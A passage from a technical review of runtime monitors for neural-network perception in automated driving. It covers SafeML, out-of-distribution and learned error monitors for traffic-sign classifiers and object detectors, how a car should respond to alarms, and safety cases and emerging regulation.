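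*Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) applied SafeML to GTSRB. The classifier was 99.73% accurate and made too few errors for a test, so the researchers removed one class from the training data, which lowered the accuracy to 97.5%. About nine in ten errors were then on signs from the removed class, which the network had never seen. Using values from the network's last layer, the researchers could completely separate groups of only wrong decisions from groups of only right ones. But a car cannot form such groups without already knowing which decisions are wrong.

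For the same reason, an alarm about a group cannot be used to reject a single decision. If 90 of 100 recent decisions are right, rejecting them all discards 90 correct readings to remove ten errors. One misread stop sign among 99 correct readings also hardly changes the group's distribution. Collecting a group takes time too. In a simulator experiment, Farhad and colleagues used groups of 120 samples, which took four seconds to collect, and by then a car may have passed the sign.

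In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these problems by applying SafeML to single images. They compared the distribution of pixel colours in each image with that in the training images of the predicted class. In ten scenarios with speed-limit signs, the check flagged all six signs the classifier had misread, but also two of the four it had read correctly. The scenarios were too few and not randomly sampled, so they do not give a reliable recall or false alarm rate.

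The comparison itself is also questionable because it may flag many ordinary signs. Arshadizadeh and colleagues show that the colours of one misread image cover a much narrower range than those of the training images, but nearly any single photograph has a narrower range of colours than hundreds of photographs together.

Accuracy monitoring uses groups for a more modest purpose, to estimate what share of recent decisions is right. Shao and colleagues used their second network for this. They compared its estimates with the true accuracy and with the classifier's average softmax confidence:

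| Test images | True accuracy | Second network's estimate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs | 97.3% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| Rotated and shifted signs | 84.0% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| Altered signs and unrelated photographs | 51.5% | 53.6% | 88.6% |
| Altered signs and adversarial images | 42.9% | 41.6% | 91.8% |

The average confidence stayed high even when more than half of the decisions were wrong, so it is a poor warning of drift. The second network's estimates were within about two percentage points of the true values. This accuracy is less impressive for the rotated and shifted signs, because the second network had been trained on that set.

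The method needs correct labels for 1% of the new images, or 100 in a set of 10,000. When Shao and colleagues instead labelled a random 1% and counted the errors, the estimates for the third set ranged from 43% to 59%, depending on which images they drew. A car cannot obtain labels while driving, but a manufacturer could label a few images from its fleet each week to detect when the classifier becomes less accurate. For the ordinary signs, the estimate implies about 265 errors in 10,000 decisions, but the method does not identify which decisions are wrong.

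## Does the method work on detectors that search whole road scenes?

A GTSRB classifier receives cropped signs, but an object detector has to find objects as well as classify them. It takes a whole camera image or a laser scanner's point cloud and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Researchers have adapted activation patterns, box monitors and Gaussian ranges to such detectors. These monitors can remove some of the incorrect boxes, but catching objects that the detector missed is much harder.

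### What changes when a network has to find objects

A detector can go wrong in four ways. It can give an object the wrong class, place the box badly, report an object where there is nothing from the classes it detects (some researchers call this a hallucination), or miss an object.

Researchers usually measure how well a detector has placed a box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the reported box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one lies 30 pixels to the side of the other, they share 7,000 pixels and cover 13,000, so the IoU is 0.54. At 40 pixels it drops to 0.43. Under the common limit of 0.5, the first box counts as a correct detection, while the second counts as both a false box and a missed object. A monitor's score therefore depends partly on where researchers set this limit.

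False alarms also add up over the objects in a scene. If a monitor flags 5% of correct boxes and a scene contains 20 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the alarms are independent.

A monitor that checks each reported box can catch a wrong class, a badly placed box or a hallucination. It can't catch a missed pedestrian, because there is no box to check. This was probably also the problem with the runway detector under heavy noise. To detect a miss, a monitor has to use the whole image or the detector's feature maps, which are grids of neuron values covering the whole scene.

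### Checking each reported object

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region. The second stage resembles a classifier for cropped images, so a monitor can read its neurons once per region.

*Real-time Activation Pattern Monitoring and Uncertainty Characterisation in Image Classification* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) did this with on/off patterns. They used PASCAL VOC, a collection of about 10,000 photographs with 20 object classes, and recorded patterns only for training boxes with an IoU above 0.5. They stored one central pattern per class instead of all the patterns, setting each neuron to its most common state in the recordings. The monitor measures the Hamming distance from a new pattern to the central one. It accepts the decision if the distance is shorter than any recorded for objects of other classes, refers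 it to a human if the distance is somewhat longer, and rejects it beyond that.

On the test images, the monitor handled 55.7% of the cases correctly by itself, referred 39.0% to a human and misjudged 5.3%. Only 28% of the detector's boxes matched a real object, so it is unclear which boxes these shares cover. A car also has no human to refer cases to. On handwritten digits, the monitor referred 36.7% of the images to a human, although the network misread only 1.2%. With an equally accurate network, the 2018 monitor flagged 7.7% of the digits at its strictest setting. One central pattern per class is probably too coarse.

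Wu, He, Cheng and colleagues applied the box monitor to object detectors in *BAM* (2024). A box monitor can filter the objects reported by an already trained detector, whereas competing methods required engineers to change the detector's design and training objective.

### Faults in the test sets

Researchers usually test such filters by running the detector on images that supposedly contain none of its classes, so every box it reports should be a hallucination. They first set the filter to accept 95% of the boxes on familiar images, then measure the share of hallucinations it also accepts, known as the FPR95. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) found errors in both sets of images.

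They examined 1,852 supposedly unfamiliar images with another detector that recognizes more than 500 classes. It found 220 objects of familiar classes, such as cars, in 104 of the images. These made up about 13% of everything that the tested detectors reported there. If a detector finds a share α of n such objects, the test counts α × n correct detections as hallucinations, so a better detector gets a worse score. Removing the faulty images lowered the FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points for a detector trained on PASCAL VOC and by 5.6 points for one trained on BDD100K, a large collection of American road scenes.

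Conversely, an estimated 16.5% of the familiar images in BDD100K and 8.7% of those in PASCAL VOC contained objects from outside the detector's classes. If the detector labels a camel as one of its known classes and the monitor rejects the box, the rejection counts as a false alarm. Engineers then have to loosen the threshold to keep accepting 95% of the boxes, which lets more real hallucinations through.

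Wu and colleagues also recommend a second evaluation that leaves out atypical familiar objects, such as birds of unusual shape or colour. Leaving them out reduced the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour monitor from 53.8% to 44.7%. However, these objects are not labelling errors, and a car will also meet unusual members of familiar classes, so the score that includes them is more realistic.

They then built new test sets and compared the nearest-neighbour monitor with a different remedy. They fine-tuned each detector on about 2,000 pictures of objects that resemble its classes without belonging to them, and taught it to treat these objects as background. The table shows how many hallucinations remained on 1,000 images of objects similar to the known classes, for detectors trained on BDD100K:

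| Detector | Original | With monitor | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| RT-DETR | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |

The monitor alone removed 38% to 49% of the hallucinations, and fine-tuning alone removed at least 69%. Fine-tuning lowered YOLOv10's average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, by about one percentage point from about 26%. The YOLOv10 counts in the last column match thresholds chosen without the atypical objects, so the YOLOv10 monitor probably rejects more than 5% of all familiar objects.

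Fewer hallucinations do not automatically make a car safer. In another experiment, a detector trained on BDD100K reported more than 1,000 pedestrians in pictures of horses. Fine-tuning on 100 such pictures reduced this to about 300. But a horse on the road is an obstacle, and the car should brake for it even if the detector labels it a pedestrian. If the detector has learned to treat horses as background, the car may not brake. The effect on safety depends on whether another part of the car detects obstacles regardless of their class.

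### One check for the whole image

In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues applied Gaussian ranges to whole images instead of single boxes. Their detector, Poly-YOLO, was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

The new monitor has one range per neuron for all images, instead of the earlier separate ranges for each class. With separate ranges, an image with a car and a pedestrian would count towards both classes, although the pedestrian affects only a few neurons, and different ones depending on where the person stands. The "pedestrian" ranges would then mostly describe streets. For each image, the new monitor counts the neurons outside their range and raises an alarm if at most 5% of 100 held-out Cityscapes images have a count at least as high.

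The monitor flagged 3 of 100 new Cityscapes images and all 100 images from each of two other driving datasets, KITTI and A2D2. It may have responded to a different camera, since KITTI also shows a German city from a moving car. Hashemi and colleagues do not report whether Poly-YOLO made more mistakes on KITTI.

Random noise had the opposite effect. At the lowest strength, the detector already found far fewer objects, but the monitor accepted 93 of the 100 images. Hashemi and colleagues consider this noise less critical because the detector still found large objects. But the missed objects would still matter if they included a distant child. At twice the noise variance, the monitor flagged 91 images.

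### Learning from labelled misses

A more direct approach, which researchers call introspection, resembles the learned error predictors for classifiers. Engineers note where the trained detector missed something in labelled images, then train a second network to predict such misses from the detector's internal activity. This monitor no longer checks whether an image resembles the training data, but training it requires labelled misses.

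Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained a monitor of this kind to find traffic signs that a detector had wrongly discarded. On Belgian as well as German signs, about 90% of its alarms were correct when it caught 80% of the missed signs.

Other monitors use only the detector's output. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) describes a monitor that compares reported objects with characteristics of labelled objects in existing datasets. The monitor also links objects across successive images, even if their class labels change. Yan, Li and colleagues develop this approach further in *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*. Tracking can reveal that a car has vanished from one frame to the next, but it can't reveal a pedestrian the detector never reported.

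### Missed persons and a second image network

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, March 2026) presents a monitor that predicts whether the detector YOLOv8 has missed a person. It compares the detector's feature maps with the output of DINO, a general-purpose image network trained on unlabelled pictures. Two small networks convert these into lists of 64 numbers, and the monitor measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small for images in which the detector found everyone and large for images in which it missed at least one person. The monitor accepts an image if the angle is below about 33 degrees.

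The design sensibly defaults to an alarm if an input produces random values, because two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular. However, an unfamiliar image may not produce random values.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained and tested the monitor on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They set its threshold to flag 5% of the ordinary images without a miss, then kept it for six unfamiliar domains, including sketches, cartoons, tattoos and bad weather. For comparison, they built similarity monitors from images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. The table shows what share of the persons in the accepted images the detector had found:

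| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Six unfamiliar domains (average) | Bad weather only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% | 66.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 32.8% | 68.3% |
| Learned from misses | 84.5% | 34.2% | 71.4% |

On ordinary photographs, where the misses are in-distribution errors, the learned monitor was far better than the similarity monitors at recognising images with a miss. Its AUROC was 92.9%, compared with between 52.5% and 54.3% for the similarity monitors, which was little better than chance.

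The percentage rises because the monitor rejects images with many misses, which are often crowded. The detector did not find any more people. If YOLOv8 missed each person independently with a probability of 35.7%, it would miss someone in 36% of images with one person and in 99% of images with ten. A monitor could therefore do fairly well by recognising crowds. Crowd recognition is probably not the whole explanation, since a monitor that used only DINO's description of the scene reached just 69.1%.

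### Layer feature attention

In *LFA* (June 2026), Keser and Knoll also train a monitor on labelled misses, but they need no second image network. The monitor, layer feature attention, takes features from four successive stages of the detector. It averages each feature over the whole image, and a small transformer network learns how much weight to give each stage. A frame counts as an error if the detector missed at least one vehicle or person.

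Keser and Knoll compared this with monitors that also learn from errors but use only the last stage or the detector's confidence scores. The strongest last-stage monitor appears in the table:

| Dataset and detector | AUROC: four stages | AUROC: last stage | Error frames missed: four stages | Error frames missed: last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 91.2% | 89.1% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 84.2% | 79.3% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
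| BDD100K, DETR | 80.5% | 77.4% | 13.2% | 33.3% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 71.6% | 69.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |

Using all four stages improved the AUROC every time. But with DETR on KITTI, the new monitor missed more than three times as many error frames at the chosen threshold. Keser and Knoll say this is because DETR was accurate enough to leave few error frames, but their published F1 scores suggest otherwise. If these scores, which combine recall and precision, refer to error frames, at least 59% of the test frames must have contained a miss by DETR.

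The label itself is a problem. If the detector misses something in most frames, perhaps a half-hidden car far away, then even an accurate alarm for missed objects would sound through most normal driving. The monitor also doesn't indicate which object is missing or whether it is in the car's path.

Keser and Knoll show two alarms that were counted as false in the test, and suggest that the monitor had detected gaps in the labels. In both pictures, however, the detector had found the unlabelled objects and missed nothing, so the alarms were still false.

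### Following a laser-scan detector over time

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, October 2026) restricts the error label to objects that matter more. Its monitor checks CenterPoint, a detector for laser scans, and a frame counts as an error only if CenterPoint misses a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A detection up to 3 metres from the true position still counts as a match.

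The monitor summarises each feature map by five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then checks the summaries of the last four frames, which cover 1.5 seconds, for signs of a miss. It was trained on 3,040 error frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The test set contained 6,019 frames from 150 other scenes, and 918 of those frames were errors.

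| Monitor | AUROC | Error-free frames flagged at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence | 43.6% | 95.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.7% | 87.4% |
| Learned from misses, one frame | 68.6% | 81.8% |
| Learned from misses, four frames | 70.4% | 75.9% |

The nearest-neighbour monitor, a similarity monitor built from error-free training frames, did better than chance but worse than the monitors trained on misses. Confidence did worse than chance, probably because busy frames contain both more misses and more objects that the detector reports with high confidence.

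Adding earlier frames helped only slightly, and the variation between training runs does not show whether the gain would hold for other scenes. The choice of layer mattered more. The best version used two early and middle layers, and adding a later one lowered the AUROC to 69.2%. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) had similarly found, in *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, that early layers reveal errors in laser-scan detectors better but require more computation.

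The monitor raises too many false alarms to be used alone. When set to catch 80% of the frames with errors, it also flags 50.2% of the error-free frames. This gives about 734 justified alarms and 2,561 false ones, so 22% of flagged frames contain errors, compared with 15% of frames picked at random. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor only as a supplement to other evidence.

They also trained it to predict misses in advance. A version with all three layers predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it identified them in the current frame. This may not amount to an early warning, because an object that the detector misses now is often still missed half a second later.

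### What happens when conditions change?

Learning from failures helps most when new failures resemble the old ones. In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, the learned monitor's AUROC fell from 92.9% on ordinary photographs to 80.3% on the unfamiliar domains. The nearest-neighbour monitor's AUROC rose from 54.3% to 68.9%, because many misses in those domains occurred on images that were in fact strange. On sketches, the detector found a higher share of the people in the images that the nearest-neighbour monitor accepted, 32.7% compared with 29.5%.

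The learned monitor was still better on average, but a threshold set on ordinary photographs gave little protection in unfamiliar domains. In the images it accepted from those domains, YOLOv8 missed about two of every three people. Zimmermann and colleagues state in their conclusion that the monitor achieves 85% on novel domains too, which contradicts their figure of 34.2%. Bad weather, the domain closest to driving, did much less harm, but the monitor's benefit still shrank there, from 20 percentage points to 5.

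The two driving studies from 2026 leave this question open. Keser and Knoll trained and tested each monitor on the same dataset. The second stage had the most weight on KITTI and the third had the most on BDD100K, so a monitor trained on one dataset may not work well on the other. TRIM's test covers one dataset and one detector. A new version of the detector would probably miss different objects, and engineers would then have to collect labelled misses again. A similarity monitor would need only new recordings from the existing training data.

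### Delay, memory and tests outside the laboratory

Most of these monitors add little computation, because the detector has already calculated the values that they read. The published figures measure different things, however:

| Monitor | Added delay | Added size | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (Wu and colleagues) | 0.30 ms | 4 MB | – |
| Knowledge-guided failure prediction | not measured | 2.6 million parameters | DINO, with 86 million parameters |
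| Layer feature attention | under 1 ms | 1.8 million parameters | – |
| TRIM | 0.16 ms | 0.4 million parameters | reading and summarising the feature maps |

The nearest-neighbour monitor processes about 3,400 boxes per second, so its 0.30 milliseconds is the time for one box. Checking twenty boxes one after another would take 6 milliseconds. TRIM's summaries take up to another millisecond per frame on a powerful desktop graphics card, which a car may not have. At four bytes per parameter, TRIM's network occupies less than 2 MB and DINO about 344 MB. Zimmermann and colleagues expect running DINO to add significant overhead and suggest checking only some frames.

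All the detector results above come from recorded public data, although the carmaker Audi and the supplier Aumovio took part in two of the studies. None of the experiments ran a monitor in a driving simulator or a moving vehicle. Researchers could use simulated scenes like those in Fail2Drive to test whether an alarm comes early enough to prevent a collision, which they cannot do with separate labeled frames.

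## What should the car do with an alarm, and what does the monitor add to a safety case?

An alarm from a similarity monitor does not provide a better reading, so engineers have to decide beforehand how the car will respond. The car can discard the classifier's reading, wait for the next frame, rely on a map or another sensor, slow down, hand control to a human driver, or stop.

### Choosing a response

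If the car discards a reading after an alarm, it drives on as if there were no sign. Missing the end of a speed limit only delays the car a little, but missing a stop sign can take it into a junction without stopping. Engineers cannot choose the response from the reported class alone, because the alarm means that class may be wrong. They also have to consider which other signs the classifier confuses with it and how dangerous the worst confusion would be.

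Waiting for another frame is often better, as long as there is time. Suppose a car approaches a possible stop sign at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and brakes comfortably at 3 m/s². To stop, it needs

13.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 32 metres.

If the alarm comes 60 metres before the line, the car can drive on for 2 seconds and collect 20 more frames at 10 frames per second. At 35 metres, it has time for two more frames. At 12 metres, it would have to brake at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road. Slowing to 40 km/h gains time because it shortens the braking distance to 21 metres.

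More frames help if a reflection or motion blur caused the alarm, but not if the sign is a new kind. Hodge and colleagues point out that a system may have to handle a blurred sign differently from one it has never seen. A similarity monitor raises the same alarm for both, so the car may have to wait for more frames to find out which it is.

The car can hand over control only to a person who is ready to drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, China's mandatory standard for automated driving requires the car to perform a "minimum risk maneuver" if that person does not respond, and the car must be able to change lanes to do so. The standard was published in July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. A driverless taxi has nobody to hand over to, except perhaps a remote operator.

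Stopping is not always safe either. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers about driverless cars that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The letter does not concern monitors, but a car whose monitor made it stop at every unfamiliar sight would often stop where emergency crews need to pass.

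The larger the share of alarms that are false, the milder the car's response should be. If a classifier misreads 0.1% of signs, a monitor that catches half of these errors with a false alarm rate of 2.2% raises about 44 false alarms for each error it catches. Even if the response always prevents the harm, the monitor makes the car safer only if an unnecessary response does less than 1/44 of the harm of an uncaught error. Easing off the accelerator probably meets this condition, but emergency braking in dense traffic may not.

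### How often would a car react?

At γ = 3, the 2018 monitor flagged 4.58% of the stop-sign validation images. A car sees each sign in many frames. If it sees a sign in 20 frames and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0458)²⁰ ≈ 61%.

Some of these alarms would be justified. But even if the classifier read every sign correctly in all 20 frames, a false alarm rate of 2.2% per frame would produce at least one alarm on 36% of signs.

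Successive frames are not independent, since they show the same sign in nearly the same light. The table compares three cases for a car that passes 60 signs an hour, assuming that the figure for stop signs applies to all of them:

| The 20 frames of a sign | Signs with an alarm | Such signs per hour | Alarms on each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 61% | 36 | 1.5 |
| Four groups of five identical frames | 17% | 10 | 5.4 |
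| All identical | 4.6% | 3 | 20 |

The average over all signs is 0.92 alarms per sign in every case. Correlated alarms fall on fewer signs, so the car reacts less often, but waiting is then less likely to end an alarm. The 2018 results contain only totals, so they do not show which case is closest to reality.

Engineers can reduce reactions by voting, for example by letting the car react only if at least three of the last five frames set off an alarm. If the frames are independent, 0.09% of five-frame groups meet this condition. A sign seen in 20 frames has 16 groups of five consecutive frames, so the car would react to at most 1.4% of signs instead of 61%. If the frames are identical, the car reacts to 4.6% of signs with or without voting.

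Voting also affects how many errors the monitor catches. Suppose the classifier misreads a sign in five successive frames. If the monitor flags each wrong frame independently with 75% probability, the highest recall consistent with the stop-sign results, it flags at least three of them 90% of the time. At 16%, the recall of the digit monitor at γ = 2, it does so only 3% of the time. Voting therefore raises recall if the monitor catches more than half of the errors and lowers it if the monitor catches fewer. It also delays the reaction by at least two frames.

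A gentler option is to leave flagged frames out of the vote on the sign's class. If the monitor flags one of 20 frames, the car still has 19 readings and doesn't need to change its driving. Isolated false alarms therefore have almost no effect. The car needs another response only if too few frames remain, such as when a new sign causes an alarm in every frame.

### Driving for the worst plausible case

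A car can also adjust its driving to its uncertainty without waiting for an alarm. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this on a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. One network detects the vehicle ahead and another the lane. The method works as follows:

1. Engineers drive the simulated car in various kinds of weather and record what the networks report together with the true positions. Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 such pairs in three hours.
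2. They train a further network to give a set of plausible true states for each report. If the report is "vehicle 30 metres ahead", the set might run from 18 to 35 metres.
3. While driving, the program picks the riskiest state in the set, which is roughly the one closest to a collision or to leaving the lane.
4. The controller steers and brakes as if that state were the true one.

Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under two main conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one.

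The 54 test scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car finished all of them safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather with the two networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased driving time by 2.8% on average. In the remaining 12, the set did not always contain the true state. On separate test data, it contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

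The benefit depended strongly on the controller, even though the perception networks were the same. Of the 15 unsafe scenarios, the correction made all 15 safe with one controller, 12 with the second and only six with the third. Tests of the perception network alone would not have revealed this difference.

The idea is harder to apply to traffic signs, because the lower speed limit is not always the safer assumption. If a sign could be a 30 or an 80 and the car assumes 30, braking from 120 to 30 on a motorway may cause a collision from behind. The second condition then fails. A workable version would have to take the road and surrounding traffic into account.

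### Learning from the alarms

Alarms also indicate which images are worth labelling for later retraining. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) describes a system that sends each flagged image to a person for the correct label. Once it has enough labelled images of a new class, it retrains a copy of the network to recognise that class.

Their monitor sorts the training values of each class into clusters, like the box monitor, but measures a distance instead of giving a yes or no. For a cluster with centre c and half-width rᵢ for neuron i, the distance of new values p is

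d = maxᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ.

At first the monitor raises an alarm if d is greater than 1 for every cluster of the predicted class. If fewer than 90% of its alarms are justified, it raises the threshold after a false alarm. For example, a false alarm at d = 1.5 might raise the threshold from 1 to 1.25. This reduces false alarms, but the monitor may then miss some later errors.

On GTSRB, Lukina and colleagues started with a network that knew 22 of the 43 classes. They allowed 1,960 questions to the person, which is 5% of the number of training images, and compared four ways of choosing the images:

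| Method | Most classes known at the end | Justified alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters | 37 | 67% |
| Box monitor | 38 | 70% |
| Softmax confidence below 90% | 34 | 75% |
| Random choice | 25 | 29% |

Choosing images with any of the three monitors worked much better than choosing them at random, but the new monitor worked no better than the older two on traffic signs. With the new monitor, the adapted network reached 87% accuracy on test images, compared with 88% for a network trained on all 43 classes from the start.

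These conditions were easier than those on a road. About half of the images initially came from unknown classes, but new kinds of sign are rare in traffic, so a far smaller share of alarms would be justified there. The system learned a class after roughly 46 labelled images, which showed many different signs because the images arrived in random order. On a road, 46 images could be successive frames of two signs, and the network might learn little more than how those two look.

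The workload would also be larger. If a car passes 60 signs an hour and takes 20 images of each, an alarm rate of 4.58% would produce about 55 alarms an hour from 1,200 images. A thousand such cars, each driving one hour a day, would produce about 55,000 flagged images. Keeping only one image per sign would greatly reduce that number.

However, labeling only the flagged images shows how many alarms were justified, but not how many errors the monitor missed. A manufacturer also has to label a random sample of the images that set off no alarm. Otherwise, retraining corrects only the kinds of error that the monitor already detects.

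Lukina and colleagues needed a total of about seven minutes on a laptop to retrain the network and monitor. They used the new network only to support the monitor, not to replace the original network. Before replacing a car's network, the manufacturer would have to test the new one, record its activation patterns again and check whether the evidence for the car's safety still holds.

### What a monitor can contribute to a safety case

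A safety case is a structured argument, supported by documented evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. According to Hodge and colleagues, engineers build one by identifying the hazards of the whole system, working out how each component could contribute to them, and deriving safety requirements for that component. The engineers then collect evidence that the component meets these requirements, and keep the argument up to date for as long as the system is in use.

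A monitor's requirements should be measurable. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating a detection rate and a false alarm rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". For example, a traffic-sign monitor might be required to flag at least 80% of misread stop signs with at most one false alarm per 100 kilometres. Engineers also need a plan for what the car does immediately after an alarm, who assesses the cause and how they correct it.

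A monitor can support several claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor flags every pattern outside the stored set | A mathematical proof or exhaustive check of the program, repeated on the car's hardware |
| It flags a stated share of the dangerous errors | Labelled errors of the final network, from many physical signs in the intended conditions |
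| False alarms are rare enough | Continuous drives, with alarms counted per sign or per kilometre |
| The response makes the car safer | Simulations and track tests of the complete car, including false alarms |
| The first four claims remain true in use | Field data, including labelled images without an alarm |

Cheng and colleagues' 2018 guarantee supports only the first claim. The published GTSRB experiments give some evidence for the second and third, but they count images rather than physical signs or kilometres. Hodge and colleagues observe that most research measures how unfamiliar data affect a network, not how the effects spread through the whole system. The fourth claim is therefore usually the weakest.

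Suppose a car passes 60 signs an hour and misreads one in 1,000 even after voting, and one misreading in ten is dangerous. The car would then make a dangerous misreading about once every 170 hours. If a monitor caught half of these and the car's response always worked, the interval would grow to about 330 hours. A driverless car would need dangerous errors to be much rarer than that, so most of the risk reduction has to come from a better classifier, independent sensors and cautious driving.

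### A safety case for a stopped car ahead

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) works through such an argument with numbers. Its monitor uses weather, road type, time of day and image quality to predict whether an object detector will miss something, without reading the network's inner layers. It learns fuzzy rules, which assign an image to a group of conditions by degree instead of with a sharp boundary.

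The program formed ten groups from the road scenes in BDD100K. Eight represented conditions in which the detector was reliable. Salvi and colleagues excluded the other two from the operational design domain (ODD). One of these consisted of dark images of city streets on clear nights. A person can read each group's rule and look at a typical image from the group, so the decision to exclude a group is easier to review than one based on a list of neuron values.

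The safety case concerns a stopped car ahead. It multiplies three numbers:

- The detector's miss rate in the permitted conditions is 0.23 per frame, including an allowance for sampling error.
- The chance that a frame contains a stopped car is 0.0022. This assumes one such car every 500 metres, a speed of 40 km/h and 10 frames per second.
- The chance that a miss leads to a crash is 1, a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

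The product is about 0.0005 crashes per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that would be 18 crashes an hour. The third number makes this estimate far too high, because in the scenario the system loses track of the stopped car only after nine misses in a row, and a crash takes five more.

If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be 0.23¹⁴, or about one in a billion, but if darkness or an unusual vehicle caused them, it could be close to 0.23. The conclusion depends almost entirely on how strongly errors in successive frames are correlated, which cannot be measured from single photographs. A useful monitor would have to interrupt these runs of misses within 1.4 seconds.

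Salvi and colleagues then compared their monitor with others on new images, using safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. The table counts only hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooked a car in the region directly ahead. The last column follows from the published scores:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Hazardous misses caught (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
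| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 | 4 of 10 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.39 | 5 of 13 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.40 | 3 of 13 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 | 11 of 13 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 | 0 of 13 |

The fuzzy monitor's safety gain on hazardous misses was zero, although according to the abstract it increased safety more than the other monitors while maintaining availability. It reduced availability only slightly because it rarely raised an alarm. It apparently flagged 84 images. The detector had missed something in 46 of them, but none of those misses was hazardous. The detector missed something in 1,088 images in total, so the monitor flagged about 4% of the images with misses.

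Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to having already excluded the worst conditions, which left little to improve. But 13 hazardous misses remained, and the neural network caught 11 of them, though only by rejecting about three quarters of the images. With so few misses, the ranking of the monitors is uncertain, and none achieved a useful safety gain at an acceptable rejection rate. The fuzzy rules may still help engineers with a different task, deciding where a detector should not operate.

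### What standards and regulations require

No major standard or regulation appears to require a monitor that compares a network's activity with its training data. ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", comes closest. It covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a camera system works as designed but misreads a sign. Developers are supposed to look for both known hazardous situations and ones nobody has thought of yet. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from 2024, adds guidance for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under either document, a developer can choose a runtime monitor as one of the safety measures.

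The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, which serve countries with different vehicle certification systems. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the UN Regulation takes effect on the date set in its text, except in countries that object or opt out.

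Both texts are built around the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft Global Technical Regulation, notes that the regulation sets no single performance figure. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests. In-service monitoring here means tracking and reporting how vehicles perform after they go on sale, not checking each of a neural network's decisions while the car drives.

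The rules address unfamiliar conditions in more general terms. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is draft guidance for manufacturers, covers systems that are outside their ODD. Under a proposed amendment from June 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would describe how a driving function responds to failures, for instance by falling back on another system or switching off. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in automated driving, calls the approach "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore make its safety case with or without a similarity monitor as evidence.

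A proposal that the Netherlands submitted to a UN working group in October 2026 may make retraining easier. As GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises it, authorities would assess how a manufacturer manages its data, model development, testing and operational monitoring. They would not need special test procedures for each AI product or a new approval for each model update. This would suit a manufacturer that regularly retrains its classifier on flagged images, but authorities would rely more on the manufacturer's own checks.

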